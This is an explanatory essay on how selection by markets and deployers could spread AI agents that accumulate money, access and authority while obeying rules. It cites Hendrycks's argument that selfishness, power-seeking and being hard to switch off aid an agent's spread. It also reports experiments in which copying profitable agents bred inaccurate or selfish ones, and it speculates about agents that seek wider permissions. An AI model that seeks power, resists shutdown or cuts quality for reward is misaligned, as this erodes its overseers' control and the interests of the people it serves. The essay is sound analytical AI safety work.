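# Selection Pressures Favoring Resource-Accumulating, Rule-Abiding AI Agents

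## What the argument claims and the ideas it uses

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out long tasks on someone's behalf, such as writing to suppliers, placing orders, buying advertising and moving money. Suppose an investor owns ten online shops and puts an agent in charge of each. All ten agents pay their taxes, honour refunds and follow the investor's instructions. Five keep a fifth of what they earn for stock and advertising and pay out the rest, while the other five keep three fifths. After a year, the shops that kept more are bigger, so the investor gives them more capital. When she opens an eleventh shop, she copies the instructions from one of those five. No agent has changed its behaviour or broken a rule, but the average agent in her shops now keeps a larger share of its earnings than it did a year ago. That share will rise again next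 year if she keeps choosing the same way.

The same reasoning applies to populations of AI agents across whole markets. If markets and deployers (the firms and people who put agents to work) fund, copy and expand the agents that gain the most money, access and influence, such agents become common, even if they all obey the rules.

AI agents already run shops for profit, though not yet well. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test from December 2026, AI models think up small businesses and compete to make the most money from real customers. One shop, Santa Picked Up, made four sales and lost $177; another, Same Day Funeral Programs, made two and lost $503. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each opened five businesses without human help, with $1,000 and a bank account for each business. All fifteen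 lost money. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first because it lost the least, an average of $89 per business, though it made no sales. Such a ranking would lead to selection only if someone copied the winner. An owner who copied this one would get more agents that hold on to their money and hardly trade, which is probably not what the owner wanted.

### The steps of the argument

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

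1. Agents differ in their *retention rate*, the share of its earnings that an agent keeps and reinvests instead of paying out to people. They differ too in how actively they seek money, computing power, access rights and authority to make decisions.
2. These tendencies pass to an agent's copies and successors.
3. Larger holdings raise an agent's *fitness*, the rate at which people or other agents copy, imitate, fund or expand it relative to others.
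4. Laws, contracts and operators' instructions forbid particular acts. They seldom cap what an agent may hold or direct.
5. So the population shifts toward *accumulation*, growth in the money, computing power, access rights or decision authority that an agent holds or directs, though every agent complies.

A *rule-abiding agent* breaks no law, contract or operator instruction that applies to it. The fourth step explains why filling a market with such agents does not block the conclusion. A ban on fraud, for example, removes fraudulent agents but does not put honest savers at a disadvantage against honest spenders. The argument has little force where a rule effectively limits accumulation, such as by capping holdings or requiring every agent to pay out four fifths of its earnings.

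The argument depends mainly on the claim that larger holdings raise an agent's fitness, but this would be false for some owners. For example, a pensioner who lives on the income from her shops will copy the agents that pay out their earnings rather than accumulate them. The conclusion therefore depends on what the people who copy the agents reward, which general reasoning about evolution cannot establish.

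Writers on the subject easily confuse three separate matters: what a single agent does, which agents become common, and who finally owns what the agents hold. In the investor's case, each agent's conduct stays constant while the mix of agents changes, and she still owns every dollar in the tills. The steady shift in average conduct can be called *population drift*, but it is different from genetic drift, in which frequencies change by chance.

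The argument differs from the claim that a single agent seeks power as a means to its goals. That claim concerns one agent's reasoning, and its truth doesn't depend on whether the agent is ever copied. The argument also differs from the claim that agents will seize resources by force or fraud, because it assumes that all the agents follow the rules.

### Lewontin's conditions

Biologists have a short test for whether a population will change in this manner. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles:

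- **Variation:** individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
- **Differential fitness:** the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
- **Heredity:** parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations.

Lewontin wrote that the population will undergo evolutionary change while these conditions hold. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory, then offers two formulations of his own.

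Lewontin's wording applies outside biology because it specifies so few conditions. He named no mechanism of inheritance, and remarked that a population would evolve just as well if offspring resembled their parents because of culture. He did not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are already under selection if one divides faster than the other. For AI agents, this means that the investor's shops don't have to compete for the same customers. Selection occurs if she opens more of one kind than of the other.

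A type's fitness also depends on its environment. Lewontin described experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues on strands of RNA that copied themselves in a test tube. In the presence of a chemical that interferes with copying, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original strand every 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. Similarly, an agent that retains 60% of its earnings has an advantage under an investor who rewards growth but none under the pensioner.

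In 1970, Lewontin complained that evolutionary biology had many theories of selection acting on things other than individual organisms but almost no direct evidence for them. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) made much the same complaint about AI in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They wrote that arguments that AI systems will evolve in harmful ways are largely abstract and leave open when and how selection will occur.

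### What AI agents inherit

Of the three conditions, heredity is the one that needs most translation, since agents have no genes. The simplest thing that one agent can pass to another is text. Pilgrim and her or his colleagues' 

experiment passed on nothing else. Pilgrim and colleagues set up populations of twenty agents, all running on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and paid them to answer arithmetic problems. The agents differed only in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before its task. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the experimenters removed it, picked one of the five most profitable survivors, had the model rewrite that survivor's prompt with some variation, and started a new agent on the result. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and never learned the payment rule. Whatever changed in such a population, no agent could have planned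 it.

*Economy of Minds* (2026) comes closer to the investor's shops. Language-model agents with different roles earn wealth by contributing to solved tasks, and those that accumulate wealth survive longer and are more likely to seed new variants. In one run, the agent that executed tasks left more generations of descendants than the planning and literature agents because it was repeatedly part of paths that earned rewards. Since the designers built in the link between wealth and fitness, the run shows what follows from such a link but cannot show that ordinary markets have one.

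People also pass on whole models. They train a published model further for their own purpose and publish the result, which others then adapt. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of machine-learning models. One IBM model had 146 recorded descendants in a tree spanning five generations. Models from the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did. Surprisingly, two models fine-tuned from the same parent were on average more like each other than like the parent, which Laufer and colleagues take as a sign that models change quickly and tend to change in the same direction.

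The study establishes that lines of descent between models exist on a large scale, but it measures likeness by comparing the descriptive text attached to each model, which covers its licence, languages, tags and documentation. We cannot determine from this text whether a behavioural tendency such as saving would survive several rounds of further training.

Imitation does not require copying code. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each chose one of three models and told it to be either collective or selfish in games that set private gain against the common good. After each round, a user looked at another user at random and copied that user's model and attitude with a probability that rose with the gap in their earnings. This favored higher earners only mildly, since the chance of copying was one half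 at equal earnings and about 73% at the largest possible gap. The copied model and attitude then produced a new strategy, rather than reproducing the other user's exact one.

Even this loose sort of heredity was enough for selfish setups to spread. When the agents played in groups of 64, collective users ended up at 11%, 9% and 19% of the population in the three games, compared with 40%, 18% and 56% in groups of four. No move in these games breaks a rule, so the selfish setups spread by lawful means. The effect of group size matters just as much, because the same models and copying rule produced quite different populations. Willis and colleagues present the results as indications of risk rather than forecasts, which seems right for games with two possible moves.

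"Offspring" needs a definition because prompts, models and habits all pass from one agent to the next. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) uses *lineage* for all the copies of one family of models that are in use, or for an agent's setup as it changes from one version to the next, and assumes that rewards determine which copies leave successors. Lo and Zhao (2026) define more terms in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. They call one cycle of improving a model or agent a generation, and they treat the configuration that a new model or agent takes over from an old one as the counterpart of an organism's heritable characteristics.

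### Hendrycks's argument of 2023

The present debate goes back to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), written at the Center for AI Safety. The paper argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition between companies and between states weakens the safety measures that would otherwise shape which systems survive. It also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Hendrycks concludes from these two premises that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. He calls an agent selfish if its behaviour helps to propagate its own information, often at others' expense, regardless of what the agent intends.

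Hendrycks supports the premise about natural selection by going through Lewontin's conditions. He expects variation because different users want different things and because a group of specialised systems outperforms copies of a single one. He thinks heredity, which he calls retention, is easy to satisfy, since developers customise earlier agents, agents may imitate other agents, and even a model trained from scratch reuses architectures and datasets that worked before. For differential fitness, he lists traits that might help a system spread, such as being useful, merely appearing useful, and being hard to switch off. He also includes power-seeking, because an agent with more influence and resources serves its creator's goals better, which encourages further adoption. This last point is an earlier version of the step from larger holdings to higher fitness.

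Hendrycks's argument is broader than the one about rule-abiding agents. He also holds that agents with weaker constraints will generally outperform stricter ones, a claim the narrower argument doesn't need. He distinguishes his view from the older picture of one machine that seeks power in pursuit of a goal. In an appendix, he contrasts "fitness convergence" with "instrumental convergence" and points out that hoarding can *reduce* fitness, because an agent that keeps all its resources may do worse than one that spends some of them on making other agents. This weakens any quick inference from selection to accumulation, since resources help an agent spread only so far as they lead to copies.

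Lewontin's conditions ensure that a population changes, but they don't determine the direction of the change. Hendrycks therefore moves too quickly when he argues that, once the conditions hold, the only open question is how intense the evolutionary pressure will be. In his own example, Chrome replaced Internet Explorer because users preferred a faster browser that worked with more sites, so selection spread something that users wanted. To conclude that selection will favor accumulation, we also need evidence from markets that those who copy agents reward large holdings.

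Biologists have since taken up the argument. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, dates the work to April 2026. The philosopher Maarten Boudry objected that present AI is domesticated, meaning humans control its copying. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeding under human control can still go wrong.

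### The Price equation

A piece of arithmetic, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970, shows how an average can move while every individual stays the same. For any measurable trait z and fitness w, it states:

change in mean z = Cov(w, z) / mean w + E(w × change in z) / mean w

Let z be an agent's retention rate and w its fitness, the number of agents in the next round that descend from it, including the agent itself if it is still running. The selection term of the equation is the covariance of the two, Cov(w, z), divided by mean fitness. The covariance is positive if agents with higher retention tend to have higher fitness, negative if they tend to have lower fitness, and zero if the two have no linear association. Dividing by mean fitness removes the effect of the whole population growing or shrinking.

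The remaining term covers transmission. "Change in z" is the difference between an agent's retention rate and that of its successors, and E(…) is the average over all agents, with more weight given to those with more successors. The term is zero when every agent is copied faithfully, because its successors then have the same retention rate.

In the example of the investor's shops, half the agents retain 20% and half retain 60%, so mean retention is 40%. After a year, each low retainer is still one shop, so its fitness is 1.0. The five high retainers have become six, so their average fitness is 1.2. Mean fitness across both groups is 1.1.

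- The average of w × z is half of 1.0 × 0.20 plus half of 1.2 × 0.60, or 0.46.
- The product of the two means is 1.1 × 0.40, or 0.44.
- The covariance is the difference, 0.02. Divided by 1.1, it gives about 0.018.

Each copy has the same retention rate as its original, so the transmission term is zero. Mean retention rises from 40% to about 41.8% in one round, even though no agent changes. Counting the shops directly gives the same result, since five at 20% and six at 60% average about 41.8%.

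If the two fitness values stay the same, the mean reaches about 54.4% after ten rounds and 59.0% after twenty. It can never pass 60%, because faithful copying only changes the proportions of the existing types. To raise the average further, somebody has to introduce an agent that retains more. An early shift of 1.8 points is also easy to miss. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) tracks six fixed types of AI, equally common at first, over 200 generations, as the type with the highest long-run growth becomes more common. When conditions change, the mix takes time to adjust, so the behaviour that people observe soon afterwards may differ considerably from what selection eventually sustains.

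The equation is an identity. It holds for any population by arithmetic alone, so it can't be used to predict anything until someone has measured the covariance. The 1.2 in the example is an assumption about how the investor behaves. If she had copied the agents that paid out most, the same calculation would have shown the mean falling.

Transmission may matter more for AI than for animals. Lo and Zhao contrast Darwinian evolution, in which each type is fixed and only the proportions change, with Lamarckian evolution, in which agents learn and their successors inherit the improvement. In their model, Darwinian adaptation to a changed environment can take arbitrarily long if the better type starts out rare. With inherited learning, the expected time to remove 99% of the lost growth is 223 generations if each generation closes a hundredth of the remaining gap, and 22 if it closes a tenth. Agents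 that learned to save and passed the habit on could therefore raise the average much faster than copying alone would, and carry it past the 60% ceiling.

Transmission can also work against selection. Suppose the investor cuts every agent's retention rate by two percentage points whenever she renews or copies its instructions. Selection still adds 1.8 points, but the cut removes 2.0, so the mean rate falls from 40% to 39.8% even though the agents that save more still multiply faster than the rest.

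## Why saving and reinvesting wins market share

The investor with ten shops chose which agents to copy, but an agent can also come to dominate a market without being copied. If it keeps more of its earnings than its rivals do, it has more to trade with next year, and its share of the market's wealth rises even if nobody understands why it does well. Economists call this *market selection*, the movement of wealth toward some kinds of trader because of how they trade, save and spend. The agent gains fitness by reinvesting its earnings, which compound from year to year.

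### Survival by results

The idea grew out of a dispute over the textbook assumption that firms maximise profit. Critics objected that managers lack the information to do so. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that when the future is uncertain, maximising profit isn't even a meaningful guide to action. One venture may offer a higher average profit than another but a wider spread of possible outcomes, and neither is "the maximum". He therefore left motives out of his theory, in which firms that make a profit survive and those that make losses disappear, however their managers reached their decisions.

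In his illustration, travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. An observer might call them wise, but they were lucky. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the travellers stranded there can drive again, and the pattern of traffic changes even though no traveller has changed course.

The same reasoning applies to a rise in wages. Suppose every employer truthfully says that higher wages won't change how many people he employs. Firms that already use little labour per unit of capital now have a cost advantage and survive more often, so the average firm ends up using less labour. Alchian described this population drift twenty years before Price published his equation. He also named the imitation of successful firms as an economic counterpart to heredity.

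Luck can easily be mistaken for merit in such a process. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, a hundred or so pairs would still be playing. Long survival therefore proves little unless we know how many started, which is a reason to be careful when an owner picks an AI agent because it ranked first among very many.

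In 1953, Milton Friedman put more weight on what happens to the winners' money. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) quotes his argument that a business whose conduct is consistent with maximising returns "will prosper and acquire resources with which to expand", while other businesses lose resources and last only as long as outsiders add more. Friedman used this argument to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit.

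Later work supports his mechanism better than his conclusion, as Blume and Easley explain in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007). Nelson and Winter modelled firms that invest out of retained earnings, with fixed prices and the same technology open to all. In their model, the profit maximisers grow fastest and take over. But prices change as capital moves, and Blume and Easley showed in 2002 that inefficient firms can then drive out efficient ones. Dutta and Radner (1999) considered firms that maximise the expected value of the dividends they pay to their owners. Such a firm keeps only a limited reserve, which a run of losses eventually exhausts. Firms that follow other rules have some chance of surviving indefinitely, so after a long time nearly all the survivors may be firms that did not maximise expected dividends. AI agents that face random losses and finance themselves from their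 own reserves would be in the same position.

### Two agents that differ only in what they keep

Take two lawful agents that each earn 10% a period on their holdings. One retains 90% of its earnings and the other 50%, so their holdings grow by 9% and 5%. The ratio of the saver's holdings to the spender's therefore rises by a factor of 1.09/1.05, or about 1.038, each period. If the saver starts with 1% of the total, that ratio must rise 99-fold before the two are equal:

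ln 99 / ln(1.09/1.05) = 4.595 / 0.0374 ≈ 123 periods

The saver takes about 64 periods to grow from 1% to 10% of the total, 59 more to reach half, and another 59 to reach 90%. The average retention rate, weighted by each agent's holdings, rises from 50.4% at the start to 70% at period 123, although there are still only two agents.

The spender's holdings still grow about 400-fold by period 123. It has also paid out more than the saver, at 5% of its holdings each period against the saver's 1%. The saver's payouts are larger only from about period 166, when it holds five times as much as the spender. An owner who could wait that long might well prefer the saver, but if a period is a year, the wait is longer than a human lifetime.

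An agent that spends more of its earnings could keep up if its judgement were good enough to earn much higher returns. An agent that pays out half its earnings has to earn 18% a period to grow as fast as one that earns 10% and retains 90% of its earnings.

### The survival index

The main result of *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) assumes complete markets, in which traders can buy a claim on every possible outcome, and total resources that never exceed some fixed limit. Under these assumptions, a trader's survival depends only on its patience and the accuracy of its beliefs, and more of one can make up for less of the other.

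The *discount factor*, β, measures patience. A trader with a β of 0.95 values a unit of consumption next period at 95% of a unit now. The *relative entropy* of its beliefs from the truth measures error. To calculate it, take each possible outcome, multiply its true probability by the log of (true probability / believed probability), and add up the results. The sum is zero if the trader's beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. The two measures combine into a survival index:

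survival index = log β − relative entropy

A trader's share falls to zero if any other trader has a higher index.

The formula can be derived from a betting market in which traders bet repeatedly on an event with two outcomes, A and B. In each round, a trader consumes a fraction 1 − β of its wealth and bets the rest, dividing it between A and B in proportion to the probabilities it assigns them. Everyone faces the same prices, so prices cancel out of the ratio of two traders' wealth. If A happens, the ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's is multiplied by (β₁ × p₁) / (β₂ × p₂), where p is the probability each assigned to A. If B happens, 1 − p replaces p. Over many rounds, the average change per round in the log of this ratio is the first trader's survival index minus the second's.

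We can place the saver and the spender in this market by treating the share of wealth each keeps as its discount factor. After a period's earnings, each has 1.10 for every 1.00 it started with. The saver keeps 1.09, or 99.1%, and the spender keeps 1.05, or 95.5%. Now the two bet on a fair coin. The spender knows the odds, but the saver believes that heads comes up 60% of the time and never revises that belief. The saver's index is still higher, at −0.030 against the spender's −0.047, so the saver ends up with all the wealth. It would lose only if it put the chance of heads above about 63%. Market selection can therefore favor thrift over accuracy, contrary to what Friedman's version of the argument would lead us to expect.

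Blume and Easley derive the general result from the traders' *marginal utilities*, the value that each trader places on one more unit of consumption. The result does not depend on the coin example or on any particular attitude to risk.

1. Competition in complete markets leads to an efficient allocation, in which no exchange across dates or outcomes could help one trader without hurting another. Efficiency fixes the ratio of any two traders' marginal utilities after every possible history.
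2. For traders i and j, the ratio of i's marginal utility to j's after t periods is a constant, times (βⱼ/βᵢ) to the power t, times the probability that j gave to the actual history divided by the probability that i gave to it.
3. Take the log of this ratio and divide by t. By the law of large numbers, the result settles at j's survival index minus i's.
4. If j's index is higher, the ratio grows without limit. Because total resources are bounded, j can never consume so much that its marginal utility drops to zero. Trader i's marginal utility must therefore be growing without limit, which happens only as its consumption approaches zero.

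Economists represent attitude to risk by the curvature of the utility function, which is how quickly marginal utility falls as consumption rises. The proof requires only that marginal utility stays above zero at any bounded level of consumption and grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Blume and Easley assume this of cautious and bold traders alike. Curvature therefore affects how fast a losing trader fades, but not whether it does.

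This result depends on resources being bounded. If total resources grow fast enough, the curvature of traders' utility also enters the index, and a trader that would have vanished in a bounded economy can take everything. Growth helps traders whose marginal utility falls slowly, because they remain willing to put off consumption as they get richer. Blume and Easley point out that the same thing happens in an economy with no uncertainty, so it would be misleading to read it as a reward for taking risks. In an economy that AI was expanding quickly, the simple index could therefore be wrong about which trader wins, though the winner would still be inclined to save.

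Incomplete markets weaken the result more. Blume and Easley construct an example with two equally patient traders and a single asset. One trader knows that the asset doubles his money each period, and the other believes that it triples his. Since there is no other asset, the informed trader cannot bet against his rival's mistake, and both earn the same return. The optimist saves more because he expects a higher return, so the informed trader's share of their joint wealth falls from one half at date 1 to about 2.5% by date 10, and keeps falling toward zero. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but markets for AI services offer few ways to bet against a rival's business plan, so optimism that leads an agent to reinvest could help it gain market share there too.

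Patience does not guarantee survival either. The same survey describes Beker and Chattopadhyay's example of an incomplete market that drives out a patient trader with correct beliefs.

An AI agent may have no preferences that a utility function could describe, only a rule in its prompt about what to retain. Market selection can still apply to such an agent, because Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that wealth also moves between traders who follow fixed rules for saving and investing. A trader who saves at the highest rate in the market and divides investments according to the true probabilities has the highest expected growth in wealth share. If only one trader does so, that trader eventually owns everything. Some perfectly rational traders lose to traders whose rules no rational trader would choose.

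### The most patient household

In 1928, the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured that differences in patience alone would divide a society into two classes. The thrifty would have as much as they could want, and everyone else would live at subsistence. Robert Becker proved a version of the conjecture in 1980. In his model, households earn wages and can save but cannot borrow against future wages. In the long-run steady state, the most patient household holds all the capital.

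A household in this model adds to its savings only if β × (1 + r) is greater than 1, where β is its discount factor and r is the return on capital. As capital accumulates, r falls until the most patient household stops adding to its savings and holds them steady. If its discount factor is 0.96, this happens at a return of about 4.2%. A household with a discount factor of 0.95 would need a return of about 5.3% to hold any wealth, so it spends its savings until it reaches the borrowing limit of zero. Even this small difference in patience is enough for the more patient household to end up with all the capital, while the other has only its wages.

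The borrowing limit in Becker's model protects the impatient by preventing them from selling claims on their future wages. They own no capital but go on living off their wages. In a complete market they could sell those claims, and their consumption would eventually approach zero.

The saver keeps gaining share when returns fall equally for everyone. In Becker's model, the return falls this way as capital accumulates, and wealth still ends up with the most patient household. Likewise, if the return drops from 10% to 4% for both agents, their holdings grow by 3.6% and 2%, so the saver still gains share, but more slowly. The saver stops gaining if its own return falls far enough because it has become large. If the spender still earns 10%, the saver's advantage is gone once its own return drops to about 5.6%, because reinvesting nine tenths of that gives 5% growth, the same as the spender's.

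### Market selection among AI traders

Computer scientists have begun to apply the theory to software. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) studies learning algorithms that invest in the same market and reinvest their wealth. An algorithm's *regret* is the growth it has missed compared with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. The log of the wealth ratio between two algorithms equals the difference in their regrets, plus a constant for their starting wealth. An algorithm therefore survives only if its regret never exceeds any rival's by more than a fixed amount. Standard algorithms whose average regret shrinks to zero can still lose all their wealth to a faster learner.

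The fastest learners in this model are Bayesian ones, which start with a list of possible models of the market and shift their bets toward those that predict well. But they can lose to slower learners if their list lacks the correct model. In one simulation, the true chances of the two outcomes were 70% and 30%. The closest model on the Bayesian learner's list was 80% and 20%, while a slower rival had the correct model among its options. During the first 10,000 steps, the Bayesian learner held at least half the wealth about half the time, so anyone copying the leader then could easily have copied the eventual loser. In the second half of the million-step run, the rival held almost all the wealth almost all the time.

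*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) describes a similar contest between language-model agents, all based on Claude Opus 4.8. Three agents bet on the same hidden fact in a pool that the winners divided in proportion to their bets. One agent saw the fact clearly, while the other two saw it through sensors that were wrong 10% and 25% of the time. After 40 rounds, the agent with the clear view held at least 99.9% of the money in all five runs. Its advantage over the agent with the 10% error rate was about 0.325 a round in log wealth, which compounds over 40 rounds to a wealth ratio of roughly 440,000 to one. In a separate market, two agents with identical information should have finished about equally rich but didn't, so wealth was not a reliable guide to what an agent knew.

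These results concern judgement rather than saving. Qian's agents spread their wealth over the possible outcomes in every round and paid nothing out, and Easley and colleagues gave no algorithm an advantage in saving. So the case for saving among AI agents still rests on the arithmetic and on older economic theory. An experiment in which language-model agents traded with different retention rates would be useful and inexpensive.

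*Economy of Minds*, the experiment in which agents earned wealth by helping to solve tasks, comes a little closer because its agents had to bid for the right to act. It includes a theorem that agents go bankrupt if they bid more than their turn is worth, while useful agents that bid less can accumulate wealth and persist. Being careful with money helps an agent survive in that setting, although it saves by paying other agents less, not by withholding anything from people.

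Capital may not stay concentrated when new strategies keep appearing. *FinEvo* (2026) followed AI trading strategies, most of which lost money, through a single day of real market data. Capital first concentrated in a few dominant strategies. New variants then restored some diversity, but disturbances near the close upset the balance again.

### What must hold for AI agents

This applies to AI agents only if they have earnings to keep. The fifteen AI-run businesses that Faisal reported on all lost money, so their retention rates made no difference. Once agents make a profit, the money has to stay with them or in accounts they direct. If an investor owns the account but the agent decides how much to put back into stock, the account grows just as it would if the agent owned it. But if the investor withdraws the surplus every month, the agent stays the same size whatever its retention rate.

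Larger holdings must also keep earning the same rate of return as smaller ones. This is plausible for an agent that trades in large financial markets, at least until its own orders move prices, but less plausible for a shop. An agent that already sells candles to everyone in town who wants them can't earn 10% on another warehouse of candles, so it would have to expand into other goods or other towns to keep its return up.

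Saving and reinvesting win market share only if earnings increase what the agent can do next. Easley and colleagues distinguish investment, where gains compound, from settings such as auctions and online retail, which economists often model as a series of separate payoffs. When payoffs are separate, a weaker competitor can keep earning a little each period without being driven out. An agent that collects a fixed fee per invoice is in this position if its operator takes the fee and its past success doesn't increase its capacity. Easley and colleagues add that gains compound in these settings too if firms reinvest their profits or if good results lead to a larger budget. A company that gives its best-performing advertising agent more to spend next quarter therefore recreates the conditions of an investment market, perhaps unintentionally.

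The process also takes time. If a period is a year, the saver takes 123 years to get from 1% of the total to half. At a return of 1% a week, it would take about 1,157 weeks, or 22 years. No present AI model will remain in use for that long. The growth can continue through many changes of model, but only if each new model takes over the same account and the same instruction about how much to retain.

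## How deployment choices spread the agents that gain most

An agent that reinvests its profits can grow without anyone's help, but few agents in 2026 have profits to reinvest. The people who deploy agents set most agents' budgets, access and authority, and they tend to give more of these to whichever agents worked last time.

### The deployment loop

Suppose a garden furniture firm has four agents buying online advertising, each with $10,000 a month. After a quarter, the marketing manager compares their results, retires the weakest agent and gives its budget to the best one, doubling that agent's budget to $20,000. She also lets the best agent read customers' order histories and stops checking its smaller purchases. The sales department then copies the best agent's model and prompt to create its own agent.

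Each of these choices is reasonable, and no agent has broken a rule. The bigger budget and wider access put more under one agent's control, and the copy makes agents of its kind more common. If the manager does the same every quarter, most of the firm's advertising money will eventually pass through large agents with broad access, even though nobody at the firm decided that it should.

The winning agent can use its new budget and the order histories to do better next quarter. Ordinary breeding has no such effect, since winning a prize doesn't make a cow give more milk. The agent's advantage also makes the next comparison unfair. If the manager ranks agents by total profit, an agent that earns 8% on $20,000 ($1,600) beats one that earns 10% on $10,000 ($1,000), so she expands the one with the lower return. Ranking by profit per dollar avoids this mistake, but it still credits the agent with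 gains that came from the order histories.

Selection starts when the manager lets results change the agents' budgets. If she kept all four on equal budgets whatever their results, they would still compete for the same customers, but the mix of agents would stay the same. How she compares the agents also affects which kinds spread. If she retires the worst agent every quarter, however well all four have done, an agent gains as much from a rival's bad quarter as from its own good one, so agents that drive up their rivals' costs could become common. If she retires only the agents that miss a fixed target, harming a rival brings no such advantage.

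The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, lists selection pressures among seven factors that can lead groups of AI agents to fail. It traces these pressures to competition, iterative deployment and continual learning. The marketing manager's choices are an example of iterative deployment. Continual learning changes the agents themselves, so it belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. The foundation expected competitive advantage to drive the adoption of autonomous agents, but said in February 2025 that most of the dynamics it described had not yet emerged.

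The loop spreads whatever the manager measures, along with any other traits the winning agents happen to share, which are harder to foresee. The Foundation is concerned with pressures that favour undesirable behaviour, but the loop does not inherently favour such behaviour.

### A market that paid for brevity and got wrong answers

Pilgrim and colleagues reproduced the loop on a small scale, using the populations described earlier, each with twenty agents that inherited only their prompts. In each of three conditions, the researchers ran ten populations for 25 rounds. In every round, all the agents worked on the same problem, such as multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other.

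In the two market conditions, each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer and did not penalize length. The other had no fine but charged agents one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. In both markets, mutated copies of profitable agents replaced the bankrupt ones.

When the market fined errors, accuracy rose from 37% in the first round to 94% in the last, and average length rose from 312 to 443 tokens. When it charged only for tokens, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, and average length fell from 309 to 160 tokens.

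The payment rules explain why selection was so strong. To break even, an agent needed 80% accuracy in the first market and answers of at most 100 tokens in the second. At the start, the average agent in either market lost more than 200 units a round, enough to bankrupt it in about five rounds. By the last round, the average agent was gaining about 70 units a round in the first market but still losing about 60 in the second, so agents in the second market were still under pressure to write less when the experiment ended.

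Accuracy fell in the second market even though no agent there ever lost money by giving a wrong answer. The market removed the agents that wrote most, and these included most of the agents that could do the sums. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model behind all the agents, does long multiplication better when it writes out the steps. Across the 1,751 agents in the three conditions, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Biologists would call accuracy here a *correlated trait*, one that shifts under selection because it is linked to another trait that brings rewards. The correlation was still 0.78 in a condition with no selection, so the link came from the model rather than the market.

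That neutral condition had no payments or bankruptcies. Each round, the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with mutated copies of randomly chosen parents. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, and length from 310 to 383 tokens. Neither change was statistically significant with ten runs, but they suggest that the model tends to make prompts more careful when it rewrites them.

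Populations in the neutral condition reached 67% without any selection, so the first market may have caused only part of the rise to 94%. The fall to 10% is stronger evidence because the rewriting step tended to push in the opposite direction. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four changes to selection. The fourth was that answers grew longer in the market that fined errors, but the difference from the neutral condition could be due to chance.

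Selection also reduced the number of families. Of the twenty founding agents in each population, an average of 6.7 still had descendants at the end of the neutral runs, 5.1 in the market that fined errors and 1.3 in the market that charged for tokens. In eight of the ten token-charging runs, every surviving agent came from one founder. When so few families are left, any quirk in the winning founder's prompt can spread to every agent, even if it did nothing to help. A firm that copies a single successful agent across all its departments risks spreading that agent's quirks in the same way.

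Prompts from the token market contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while those from the other market told the agent to double-check its calculations. An owner could catch this kind of drift by reading the prompts, but could not do so if the change were in a model's weights.

Real customers might stop paying for a service that is wrong nine times out of ten. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that poor performers are less likely to succeed where someone verifies the work, but point out that in some domains nobody can or does. Most buyers also pay for both quality and economy, a combination the experiment did not include. It used one model and one kind of task, and its agents never traded with each other. Its figures are therefore weak evidence of how far quality would fall in a real market.

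The experiment did not measure accumulation. An agent's balance determined only whether it survived. The researchers chose parents by average profit per round, so a newer agent could outrank an older one that held more. Agents could not spend their balances or pay them out, and an agent with 3,000 units got the same question and the same fee as one with 30. The experiment therefore shows that copying profitable agents can change a population, and that a trait nobody pays for can change with it. It does not show that agents spread more when they hold more or keep more of what they earn.

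Accumulation could still spread as a correlated trait. If agents that ask for wider permissions finish more jobs, and owners pay only for finished jobs, agents that seek access would become common for the same reason that bad arithmetic did. The same experimental design could test this, using prompts that differ in how readily the agent asks for new tools and a market where those tools are free.

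### Users who copy their neighbours

In that experiment, the researchers decided which agents to copy. Outside the laboratory, people often copy a setup from someone they know who seems to be doing well. Willis and colleagues simulated this with 512 users who copied each other's choice of model and attitude. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Before the simulation, each model wrote 512 strategies for each attitude in each game and turned them into code, so that the games could run without further calls to the models.

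The three games lasted 20 rounds each. Players could not communicate, and all they learned after a round was how many others had cooperated.

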